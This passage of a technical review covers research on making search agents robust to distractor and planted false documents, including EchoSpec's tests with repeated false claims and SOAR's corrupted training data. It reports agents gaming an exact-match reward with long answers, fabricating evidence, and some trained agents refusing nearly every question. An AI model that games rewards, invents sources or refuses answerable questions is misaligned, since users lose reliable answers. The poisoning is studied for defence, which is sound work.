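| Model | Untrained | Prompting | SFT | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

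RARE gave the best average for each of the three models, but it improved the 30B model by only 2.8 points, compared with 8.8 for the 4B model. Most of the 4B model's gain came from the outcome reward, which had almost no effect on the 30B model.

### What the averages hide

These averages are harmonic means. For n tests with scores x₁ to xₙ, the harmonic mean is

n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ)

Low scores pull the harmonic mean down sharply. Scores of 80 and 20 have an ordinary mean of 50 but a harmonic mean of 32. This exaggerates the improvement of the DeepSeek model, whose harmonic mean rose 306%, from 6.3 to 25.6, while its ordinary mean rose 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. Its increase from 0.8 to 7.2 on one of the customer-service tests would alone have lifted the harmonic mean to 17.4.

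The scores for the separate tests are also lenient. Except in the customer-service tests, a score is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, or one of a different number if the original test specified it. A distractor could therefore mislead a model on most attempts without lowering its score much.

A bigger problem is that the paper gives two different sets of untrained scores for the Qwen models. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B averages 32.7 in the comparison of seven models and 24.6 in the training experiment. On competition mathematics, it scores 59.3 in the first and 14.4 in the second. If 32.7 is the right baseline, RARE improved the average by less than a point. The 30B model instead scores lower in the comparison (35.0) than in the training experiment (41.6). The largest gain the paper reports for Qwen3-4B, from 35.7 to 55.5 with random documents, also appears to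 contain an arithmetic error, because the eleven scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of 44.6.

Lee and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train a model on the same questions without distractors. Training with RARE also raised scores on clean questions, so at least part of the improvement probably came from practice at answering questions in general.

### The retrieval tests on their own

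Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hard negatives for NoisyInstruct by the same procedure as for NoisyBench, so on the reasoning and alignment tests the models faced the same type of noise they had seen in training. The researchers checked the two sets for overlap and found that their hard negatives were only 31% similar. But the measure compares the meaning of texts, so it would probably miss a shared style that a model could learn to recognise.

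The retrieval tests are a better check on transfer because their hard negatives came from elsewhere. The table gives the scores with those negatives, and the last column is an ordinary mean.

| Model | Training | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 26.5 |
| | None, prompting | 30.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| | SFT | 13.1 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
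| | Outcome reward | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 27.4 |
| | Outcome reward and RARE | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek 8B | None | 21.1 | 26.0 | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| | None, prompting | 13.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 | 17.1 |
| | SFT | 25.3 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| | Outcome reward | 26.9 | 47.0 | 34.3 | 36.1 |
| | Outcome reward and RARE | 22.8 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 37.5 | 61.0 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
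| | None, prompting | 41.8 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| | SFT | 29.7 | 38.6 | 22.9 | 30.4 |
| | Outcome reward | 40.5 | 63.3 | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| | Outcome reward and RARE | 42.5 | 65.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |

Training Qwen3-4B with RARE raised its mean score by 3.2 points on the retrieval tests, 10.4 on the reasoning tests and 13.1 on the alignment tests. The larger gains on reasoning and alignment are consistent with the model having partly learned to recognise the procedure's distractors. Most of the damage from distractors on the retrieval tests remained. On MultihopRAG, the untrained model scored 75.8 without distractors and 29.0 with them, and training raised the second score only to 32.0.

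The larger models don't fit this pattern. The 30B model gained more on retrieval (4.9 points) than on reasoning or alignment, although a better prompt achieved almost as much without training. The DeepSeek model improved most of all on retrieval, but it did better with the outcome reward alone than with RARE. These results give some support to using reinforcement learning on noisy examples to handle unfamiliar distractors, but much less to the idea that the gains come from rewarding citations.

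### Why supervised fine-tuning failed here and not in RAGShaper

Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of SFT to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities as it learns from new examples. But Tao and colleagues used only SFT to train RAGShaper's models, and the model trained with distractors beat the one trained without them.

The two results may not conflict. Lee and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained version, but RAGShaper's results include no untrained model, so SFT may have done harm there too.

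If RAGShaper's training did improve on the untrained model, the source of the examples is the most likely reason. In NoisyInstruct, the model learned to reproduce answers and hints from an outside corpus. RAGShaper's examples also came from another model, but they were complete searches like those the student would later carry out, and each ended in a correct answer. Misrahi and colleagues had found that answer style had a similar effect, since training on a teacher's longer answers produced much better models than training on short reference answers.

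Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on MuSiQue questions, with the gold documents hidden among up to 18 distractors. For SFT, they had the model answer each question eight times and trained it only on its correct answers. This raised a combined score for answers and citations from 25.6 to 51.1, while reinforcement learning on questions with the same number of distractors reached only 46.2. SFT on noisy prompts can therefore work well if the model is trained on its own correct answers. Reinforcement learning shares this advantage because it also makes some of the model's own answers more likely.

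SFT was less dependable, however. When half of the training questions had almost no distractors and the other half had all of them, SFT scored 31.3, while reinforcement learning scored 54.5. Huang and colleagues attribute SFT's low score to the difficulty of generating enough good answers to the hardest questions. But the successful version used only the hardest questions, so a shortage of good answers should have hurt it more.

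NoisyInstruct's single-prompt format is a weaker explanation. The format alone does not make SFT fail, since Huang and colleagues also used single prompts and their SFT succeeded. Several rounds of search may still make good habits easier to demonstrate, because RAGShaper's agent can check a suspicious claim with another search, while NoisyInstruct puts everything in one prompt.

Forgetting could explain some of the results. SFT cut the 30B model's score on competition mathematics from 55.3 to 30.6 with hard negatives, which looks like a general loss of reasoning ability. RAGShaper's tests covered only question answering, so they would not have revealed a similar loss. Comparing clean scores before and after SFT would help distinguish forgetting from increased vulnerability to noise.

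Forgetting does not explain everything, because SFT did not always fail. With random documents, it lowered the DeepSeek model's harmonic mean from 11.6 to 8.9 but raised the ordinary mean from 36.2 to 41.3. The harmonic mean fell largely because one customer-service score dropped from 1.7 to 1.1. Truncation may also have hurt SFT. The SFT runs cut off examples at 8,192 tokens, while most of NoisyBench's distractors are longer than 12,000. If the training distractors were equally long, many examples would have lost part of their text.

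A fairer comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning would apply the method of Huang and colleagues to NoisyInstruct. Each model would answer the noisy questions itself, and SFT would use only the answers that the judge accepted. If that closed most of the gap with reinforcement learning, then training on answers from outside the model caused most of the gap.

### ZeroSearch: a language model in place of the search engine

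NoisyInstruct's models never search. Training an agent to search requires many queries, and a real search engine charges for each one and returns documents of unpredictable quality. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) simulated the search engine with a language model during training. They put the cost of about 64,000 queries at $587 using Google and $71 running their largest simulator.

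To teach its simulator to imitate search results, ZeroSearch first had a language model answer questions using a real search engine, and collected its queries and the documents that came back. A judge model labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't. ZeroSearch then fine-tuned the simulator to produce either kind of document on request. The simulator's prompt contains the word "useful" or "noisy", the agent's query, the original question and the correct answer. The simulator writes five documents of about 30 words each.

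For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France (Tom Dumoulin), one useful result lists Dumoulin in second place. The noisy results mention prize money for second place, a time gap between riders, and Joop Zoetemelk's second place in 1978. These are typical search distractors, which are on topic or about the wrong year, and none gives a false answer for 2018. The useful result wrongly puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third place. The simulator was trained to imitate search results and supply the answer, but the procedure doesn't check its other facts.

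The share of noisy results rises during training. At step i of m, the probability that a search returns noisy documents is

p(i) = p(start) + (p(end) − p(start)) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

For the 7B model, p rises from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through training, 4^(1/2) is 2, so the fraction is 1/3 and p is 0.25. Most of the increase comes late, after the agent has learned to write queries and answers in the right format.

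Sun and colleagues used the F1 score between the agent's answer and the reference as the reward. With exact match, their agents had learned to write very long answers to raise their chance of including the right one. A strict exact match would reject such answers, so the check was presumably looser. As in Search-R1, they left the text of the documents out of the training update.

### What happened with real search results

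In the tests, every agent used live Google results. For comparison, the researchers trained Search-R1 on Google results with the same F1 reward. The table gives the average exact match, in per cent, over seven question sets.

| Model | Noise in ZeroSearch training, start to end | Search-R1, trained with Google | ZeroSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0 to 75% | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0 to 75% | 38.2 | 39.1 |
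| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 0 to 25% | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | 0 to 25% | 28.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 25 to 50% | 34.2 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 25 to 50% | 30.5 | 31.0 |

ZeroSearch was ahead on average for every model, by 0.5 to 3.6 points, but with the 7B base model, Search-R1 did better on Natural Questions, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue. Gaps this small are also uncertain because, judging by the scores, most of the question sets seem to have about 500 questions, and Bamboogle only 72. The safest conclusion is that the simulator trained agents about as well as Google did.

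The result still shows that an agent can learn from invented documents and then work with real ones, with no sign that it depends on the simulator's style. The simulator's imitation of real results seems to help. With Qwen2.5 3B as the agent, the average score was 31.5% with a 14B simulator that was only prompted and 34.5% with a fine-tuned one.

It is much less clear that the noise helped. Training with even the weakest simulator, a 3B model with no fine-tuning, raised the 3B agent's score from 8.8% to 29.4%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from learning to search and answer in the expected way. Sun and colleagues did not train an agent on useful documents alone, which would have shown what the noisy ones added. The noise was also modelled on the search results the agents saw in the tests, so the experiment does not show whether they would resist planted falsehoods.

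The simulator has another weakness. Because its prompt includes the correct answer, it can return a useful document even for a clumsy query that would get poor results from a real search engine. An agent could therefore learn less about writing queries from the simulator than from Google, though the difference seems to have been small, judging by the test scores.

### Does it help to start with easy examples?

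Sun and colleagues credit part of their success to the gradual increase in noise. When they kept the probability of noisy results at 0.5 throughout training, the average score fell from 34.5% to 32.6% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 36.1% to 34.8% for Llama. But the gradual schedule also contained less noise overall, with an average probability of about 0.10 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. The agents may have done better because they saw fewer useless documents, rather than because the noise increased gradually.

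Huang and colleagues separated the order of the examples from the amount of noise. Their reward had a part for the correct answer, a part for citing the gold documents, with a penalty for each wrong citation, and a part for format. They compared three ways of choosing distractors for the training questions:

- "Max" gave every question the full number of distractors.
- "Linear" increased the number steadily during training.
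- "Min-max" gave half of the questions the minimum, usually one distractor, and then gave the other half the full number.

On MuSiQue, the linear version had a combined answer and citation score of 51.1, and training on the same examples in random order gave the same score. The easy examples helped regardless of when the model saw them. If the same is true of ZeroSearch, its advantage over constant noise came from using less noise overall. *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) also describes a method that goes from easy to hard. It alternates between creating noisy contexts that lower the model's reward and training the model on them, much as ATM did with its attacker.

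The next table gives F1 for the answers alone on MuSiQue, in per cent. The last column is the loss caused by the distractors.

| Training | Gold documents only | With distractors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 25.9 | 15.3 |
| Max | 54.6 | 40.9 | 13.7 |
| Linear | 61.1 | 44.7 | 16.4 |
| Min-max | 65.1 | 47.2 | 17.9 |

Min-max training gave the best answers with distractors present, but it also left the largest loss in score from adding them. It made the model better at answering from documents in general, and much of that skill carried over to noisy prompts. Only max training reduced the loss from its level before training, and only by 1.6 points. Min-max training is the better choice for getting correct answers, but its higher score is misleading as evidence that the model learned to resist distractors.

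Answer format also accounts for a large part of these gains. When Huang and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting, max training raised F1 with distractors from 25.9% to 38.0%, about four-fifths of the gain from the full reward. Min-max training with only the format reward reached 41.3%, slightly better than max training with every reward.

The results on the other two question sets were similar, but the differences were smaller. With distractors, min-max training beat max training by 2.8 points of answer F1 on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA. Every prompt included the gold documents, so none of these experiments tested whether a model would abstain when the evidence is missing.

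### When corrupted documents teach the agent to ignore its sources

Training on misleading documents with an outcome reward can also teach a search agent to give answers that do not depend on what it retrieved. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhejiang University and Microsoft, calls this evidence fabrication and measured how often it happens. GPT-5.6 Sol read each trajectory and judged whether the reasoning or the answer relied on the facts provided, regardless of whether the answer was right, so the term covers correct answers from memory as well as invented ones. By this measure, Search-R1 fabricated evidence in 16.08% of cases (7.57% of its correct answers and 24.14% of its wrong ones).

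SOAR is designed to make the source of each answer visible. For every query, the agent receives search results and also answers from memory, in a separate prompt without its earlier reasoning. It then sees both, labelled, and must declare which one it is using. It earns a reward if its answer matches the declared source, in addition to the usual outcome reward. This reduced fabrication to 4.05%. Some of that reduction may come from how fabrication is defined, because an answer recalled in this way could count as part of the information provided.

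The researchers then corrupted 5% of the training examples. They chose questions on obscure subjects that the model could already answer from memory, and replaced the correct evidence with misleading information. In these examples, the agent earned the reward only if it ignored the documents and answered from memory. The table gives the results, in per cent, for SOAR, Search-R1 and two other methods of training search agents by reinforcement learning.

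| Method | Exact match, normal training | Exact match, corrupted training | Fabrication, normal training | Fabrication, corrupted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.5 | 37.6 | 16.08 | 18.23 |
| IKEA | 40.2 | 36.4 | 13.19 | 14.98 |
| AutoRefine | 42.5 | 39.2 | 11.45 | 12.96 |
| SOAR | 44.8 | 42.9 | 4.05 | 4.38 |

Every agent became less accurate and relied less on its documents. Search-R1 lost 5.2 points on multi-step questions but only 2.5 on single-step ones, perhaps because an agent that relies on its memory at one step carries any mistake into the next. SOAR lost less than the others, but its fabrication rate still rose by 8% relative to its starting rate, compared with 13% for Search-R1. The accuracy figures match the study's results for 7B models, and the fabrication figures match those for 3B models, so the two halves of the table probably describe different agents.

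The drop in accuracy is large for a change to one example in twenty, and repeating the training runs would show how much of it was chance. But a drop makes sense, because the corrupted examples rewarded the model for no longer trusting the search results. RbFT encouraged the same habit by training models to give the correct answer when given five false documents. ZeroSearch's agents coped with far more noise, up to three-quarters of searches by the end of training, but their noisy documents merely lacked the answer, so training rewarded the agents for searching again.

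## Repeated false claims: EchoSpec

SOAR's corrupted examples removed the correct evidence from the agent's view. On the web, that evidence usually still exists, but sites can reprint or reword a false claim until a search returns a page of copies and only one document that settles the question. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) of Tsinghua University measured how often search agents follow such copies, which they call echoes, and trained agents to search past them.

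In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. They also showed that language models can mistake copies for confirmation. The 14B model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people when given one report of each claim, and 90% when given three identical reports from three outlets. Adding a note that all three reprinted the same wire story made no significant difference to phi4's results. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim but also rejected the true ones, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three copies as one source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that instructing models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

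### What eight copies do

One of EchoSpec's test questions asks when the person who hired William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and its article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. Yang and colleagues added eight differently worded passages stating that Flannery worked for Hearst and that Hearst entered publishing in 1890. Search-R1 retrieved three of these passages in its first search and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

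The full test has 1,114 multi-step questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, with three results per search and a limit of four searches. The gold passage, which states the correct answer, stayed in the collection throughout. The main measure is deference, the share of an agent's correct answers on the original collection that it changes to the planted answer.

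Eight copies of a false claim overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers across five untrained models and seven released search agents. Larger models did no better, with Qwen2.5 deferring to the claim on 61% of these questions at 7B and 63% at 32B. These percentages cover only the questions that a model had answered correctly, which were a minority because the test was hard. The untrained 7B model answered about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly without the planted claims.

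Adding eight copies of the true answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57% for Search-R1 and the three Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B, while adding eight copies of a false one lowered it to 5–9%. Search-R1 made an average of 2.49 searches on the original collection but about 1.9 with either kind of copy, because it stopped once a passage stated an answer.

An outcome reward encourages this habit. In ordinary training collections, the first passage that states an answer is often right, so an agent can earn the reward by repeating that answer. Search-R1 deferred more than the untrained 7B model at every number of copies, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated its training method on their own questions. But reinforcement learning sometimes reduced deference. Exact-match training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's deference to eight copies from 70.0% to 66.7%, and Qwen2.5 7B's deference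 to a single copy from 41.9% to 35.2%.

The effect on abstention was much clearer. When Yang and colleagues removed the gold passage, the untrained 7B model abstained on 47% of questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on only 3–14%, although the prompt still allowed it to, because an exact-match reward does not penalise guessing. But the untrained model was not very good at noticing missing evidence either. Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so training had mostly removed a general reluctance to answer.

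The same thing happens without search. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems could cut models' refusals of unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones largely fixed this. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct then refused 85% of the problems in one unanswerable set, compared with 8% after standard training, but scored up to seven points lower on answerable problems.

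### Is the fault in searching or in reading?

To find where the agents went wrong, Yang and colleagues split the questions each agent had previously answered correctly by whether it had retrieved the gold passage. The table shows the results with eight false copies, in per cent. The last row shows a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers but without the rest of EchoSpec's method.

| Agent (Qwen2.5 7B) | Found the gold passage | Deference when found | Deference when not found |
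|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1 | 30.8 | 69.7 |
| Exact-match training | 31.2 | 33.7 | 81.9 |
| Training with a penalty | 22.1 | 24.5 | 84.5 |

With a single copy, the agents found the gold passage for 53–72% of the questions, and when they found it, they deferred to the false claim on 27–39%. Eight copies were therefore no more persuasive than one once an agent had the evidence. The extra copies mainly filled the top results and ended the search. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at finding the evidence, not at weighing it.

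*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that write research reports. An agent's early reading affects its later queries, its choice of documents and when it stops. Its report can then be faithful to everything it read and still give a one-sided picture of the available evidence.

However, the split does not prove that finding the passage prevents deference. Agents may have found the gold passage mainly on easier questions, which they were less likely to get wrong anyway. A better test is to make an agent search more. Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, with a tool that never returned the same passage twice. Search-R1 found the gold passage for 29.5% of all questions, up from 14.0%, but its deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%.

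More searching did not help much because the agents often used the extra searches to look up the planted answer. One question was who wrote the song sung by the performer of "The Story", Brandi Carlile. The correct answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the planted passages named his twin, Tim. Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he is a songwriter for Carlile, and gave his name as the answer. The forced agents also sometimes followed the majority even after retrieving the gold passage. So an agent needs to choose better queries and rely on the correct passage when it retrieves one.

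### Five ways to alter the collection

EchoSpec trains on a collection altered in five ways, each with a known correct output. The table shows what each would mean for the question about Hearst.

| Version | Change to the collection | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dup | Adds paraphrases of the gold passage | 1887 |
| Inject | Adds short passages stating 1890 | 1887 |
| Consistent | Adds the same short passages, stating 1887 | 1887 |
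| Rewrite | Edits the gold passage to state 1890 | 1890 |
| Delete | Hides the gold passage and others that give away the answer | Abstain |

The false claims in Inject and the true ones in Consistent come from the same text, with only the answer swapped in the title and body, so the style of a claim gives no clue to whether it is true. This is meant to prevent the kind of shortcut BiDAF used with planted sentences. A simple word-based classifier could barely separate true claims from false ones. Its AUC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of one true and one false claim, was 0.60–0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

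The planted true and false claims match each other, but both still differ from genuine Wikipedia passages because they are short and offer no support. An agent could therefore learn to distrust unsupported claims in general. This is sensible when better evidence is available, but it makes the agent miss some correct answers when the claims are true. With eight copies of a true claim, produced by the writer used in training, EchoSpec's 7B agent answered 44.2% of questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for the untrained model and 62.5% for Search-R1.

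The training teaches an agent to discount repetition, but not to distinguish it from agreement between independent sources, which is a good reason to believe a claim. The extra passages in Dup paraphrase one source, so they add no new evidence, and none of the five versions includes several sources that established the same fact independently.

Delete needs a check because Wikipedia often states a fact in more than one place. The software searches with the question, the article title plus the answer, and the gold passage. It then hides related passages that reveal the answer. It repeats this for up to four rounds and discards the question if the answer still turns up. RAGShaper's training had no comparable cases.

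### Guided demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows sometimes, and the untrained models rarely searched past the first set of copies. EchoSpec therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B. That model was no better at resisting copies on its own, so Yang and colleagues added a note to its prompt that named the chain of articles leading to the answer. For the Flannery question, the note would name the articles on Flannery and Hearst. They also instructed the model to search for people and things in the question, not the claimed answer.

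A model that knows the route could simply jump to the last article, which would teach the student to guess. Three filters guard against this:

- The model must retrieve the gold passage and give the correct output. If the evidence is missing, it must search at least three times before abstaining.
- It may not search for an article named in the note until a retrieved passage has mentioned that article, unless the question does so. It could not search for Hearst, for example, before reading that Flannery worked for him.
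- Its reasoning may not mention the note.

These filters are stricter than RAGShaper's, which checked only the final answer. They left 3,582 demonstrations, including 940 with false copies and 246 with missing evidence. Yang and colleagues then removed the note, so the student model trained on only the plain question and a search that appeared unguided.

### A price for wrong answers

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the output and on what the agent retrieved:

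- 1 for a correct answer if the agent found the gold passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- 0.25 for a correct answer if it did not find the gold passage
- 0 for abstaining when the evidence was available
- −λ for anything else, where λ is 0.1

Suppose the agent has the gold passage and its answer has a probability p of being correct. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

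p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. An answer with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045 on average, so the agent should abstain. An answer with a 20% chance earns 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, so the agent should give it.

The low threshold of 9% applies only when the agent has found the evidence. If it hasn't, the passage may be missing, in which case abstaining earns 1. If the agent is 50% sure of its answer and there is a 10% chance that the passage is missing, answering earns an average of 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.075, while abstaining earns 0.1. Abstaining is therefore better even at 50% confidence. EchoSpec's formula for this situation gives a threshold of 29%, but it assumes that the question is answerable.

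The agent also earns a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the gold passage and the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it encourages searching without affecting that choice.

Penalties tied to a confidence threshold predate EchoSpec. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating such thresholds in test instructions, and *TruthRL* (2025) found that a three-way reward preserved abstention while a two-way reward reduced it almost to zero. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained a small Qwen3 model on logic puzzles with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. With λ = 1, the model's errors fell from about 15% to below 2%, and it abstained much more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

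### How a standard step erases the penalty

The usual form of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used with NoisyInstruct, often cancels the effect of λ. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose that, out of six attempts, two abstain when they could have answered and four are wrong. With λ = 0.1, the average reward is −0.067, so the abstentions are 0.067 above average and the wrong answers 0.033 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.047 gives 1.41 and −0.71. With λ = 1, the differences and the standard deviation are both ten times as large, so the results are the same. In any group with abstentions and wrong answers but no correct ones, a tiny penalty therefore pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one.

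When Yang and colleagues trained this way with λ = 0.1, the model was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. EchoSpec subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise finds that dividing by the standard deviation, not subtracting the average, changes what a model is trained to do. Mohamadi and colleagues had used Dr. GRPO, which also omits this division.

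This may also explain a collapse reported in *To Answer or to Abstain*. Its search agents, trained with standard GRPO and a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, refused 99.9% of questions. The remedy was to give a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model could usually answer, and to lower the reward further whenever the agent abstained too often. When training started from an agent already taught to search, this raised precision, the share of its answers that were correct, from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

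In EchoSpec's tests, however, the agent released with that method never abstained when evidence was missing. In one of these tests, nearly 60% of its runs ended with a request for a fifth search, which exceeded the four-search limit, but raising the limit to eight barely helped. The agent also abstained on about 1% or less of ordinary questions, far below the 19% in the method's original tests, so the version or setup probably differed.

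### Results

The table gives the main results as percentages, averaged over two test sets. The results for the EchoSpec version of Qwen2.5 are also averaged over three training runs.

| Agent | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 3 copies | Deference, 8 copies | Gold passage found, 8 copies | Correct, 8 copies | Abstained, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
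| Search-R1 | 46.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 13.3 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exact-match training | 35.2 | 59.5 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, EchoSpec | 14.3 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.3 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EchoSpec | 11.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 52.5 |

EchoSpec cut deference to eight copies of a false claim to between 29% and 31% for both models, and a 3B version of Qwen2.5 reached 30.4%. ZeroSearch did worst of the agents. Training on noisy documents that merely lacked the answer evidently did not prepare it for documents that repeat a wrong one.

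EchoSpec's search tool hides passages that the agent has already seen, so a second search cannot return the same copies. The tool accounts for little of EchoSpec's advantage over the seven released agents. They still deferred on 60–75% of questions when using the same tool, and EchoSpec's deference rose only to 31.6% without it.

Better searching accounts for only part of the improvement. EchoSpec's detailed results imply that its trained 7B agent found the gold passage for about 45% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 20% for the untrained model. When the passage was found, the trained agent deferred on about 9% of questions and the untrained model on 31%. When it wasn't found, the rates were about 44% and 70%. A change in how often the passage was found would have reduced deference by only about 10 points on its own, but the actual reduction was 30. The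 comparison is rough because the two models had answered different questions correctly, but it suggests that training also changed how the agent used the copies it read.

Large failures remain. With eight false copies, the two agents in the table found the gold passage for only 26–27% of all questions. The 7B agent answered 16.7% of questions correctly, down from 27.3% on the original collection. Search-R1's accuracy fell much further, from 26.3% to 6.8%. An agent can also show low deference without giving helpful answers, because abstaining or making a different mistake does not count as deference.

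Abstention improved less than resistance to copies. EchoSpec's 7B agent still answered most questions with missing evidence. It abstained on 37.6% of them, less often than the untrained model, and on 27.8% of questions with available evidence. The Llama agent distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

On seven ordinary question sets with no planted claims, EchoSpec's 7B agent answered fewer questions correctly than Search-R1 (34.9% against 38.4%). But it declined some questions, and a larger share of the answers it gave were correct (47.1% against 38.4%). Search-R1 gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions that EchoSpec declined, so abstaining avoided about seven errors for every two correct answers it gave up. AutoRefine, another search agent, may still suit many users better, because one version almost never abstained and was correct on 44.7% of the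 questions.

Other attempts to train models to abstain have given mixed results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3 14B without retrieval and found no consistent gain from their changes to its reinforcement learning. Adding a separate model to release or withhold each answer worked better. On TriviaQA, this raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, though, the system scored worse than one that always abstains.

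### Which parts of the training mattered

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent. Several rows come from a single run, and deference varied by about 4.5 points between runs of the full method, so small differences mean little.

| Version | Deference, 8 copies | Gold passage found, 8 copies | Correct, 8 copies | Abstained, evidence missing |
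|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| Demonstrations only | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 33.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.5 |
| No penalty for wrong answers | 29.3 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| Full reward without the gold passage | 31.1 | 26.5 | 16.9 | 39.6 |
| No search bonus | 29.1 | 26.2 | 15.8 | 40.7 |
| Demonstrations by the 7B model | 51.5 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 36.9 |

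The demonstrations mattered most. Without them, reinforcement learning left the agent more vulnerable than the untrained model, presumably because it had so few successful searches to learn from. Their quality also mattered. When the 7B model produced the demonstrations from the same notes, the full method did no better than training on the 32B model's demonstrations alone. Much of EchoSpec's success therefore depends on a stronger teacher that is told where the evidence is.

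Removing the penalty hardly changed deference and raised the number of correct answers, but it cut abstention when evidence was missing from 37.6% to 20.6%. The search bonus and the lower reward for answers without the gold passage had no clear effect on deference when the 32B model wrote the demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of leaving out each of the five kinds of altered collection one at a time, or of training on false claims without the matching true ones. The matched wording is a sound precaution, but its contribution to the result is unknown.

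### Filtering the results instead

A filter can remove suspicious passages without training. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by the similarity of their vectors and discards a group whose members are unusually alike. The language model then compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge. *TrustRAG* and *SeCon-RAG* (2025), another filter that groups passages, both assume that passages written to promote the same false answer will resemble one another.

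Yang and colleagues tried TrustRAG and other defenses on the untrained Qwen2.5 7B. The table compares them with EchoSpec, in per cent.

| Method | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 3 copies | Deference, 8 copies | Gold passage found, 8 copies | Correct, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
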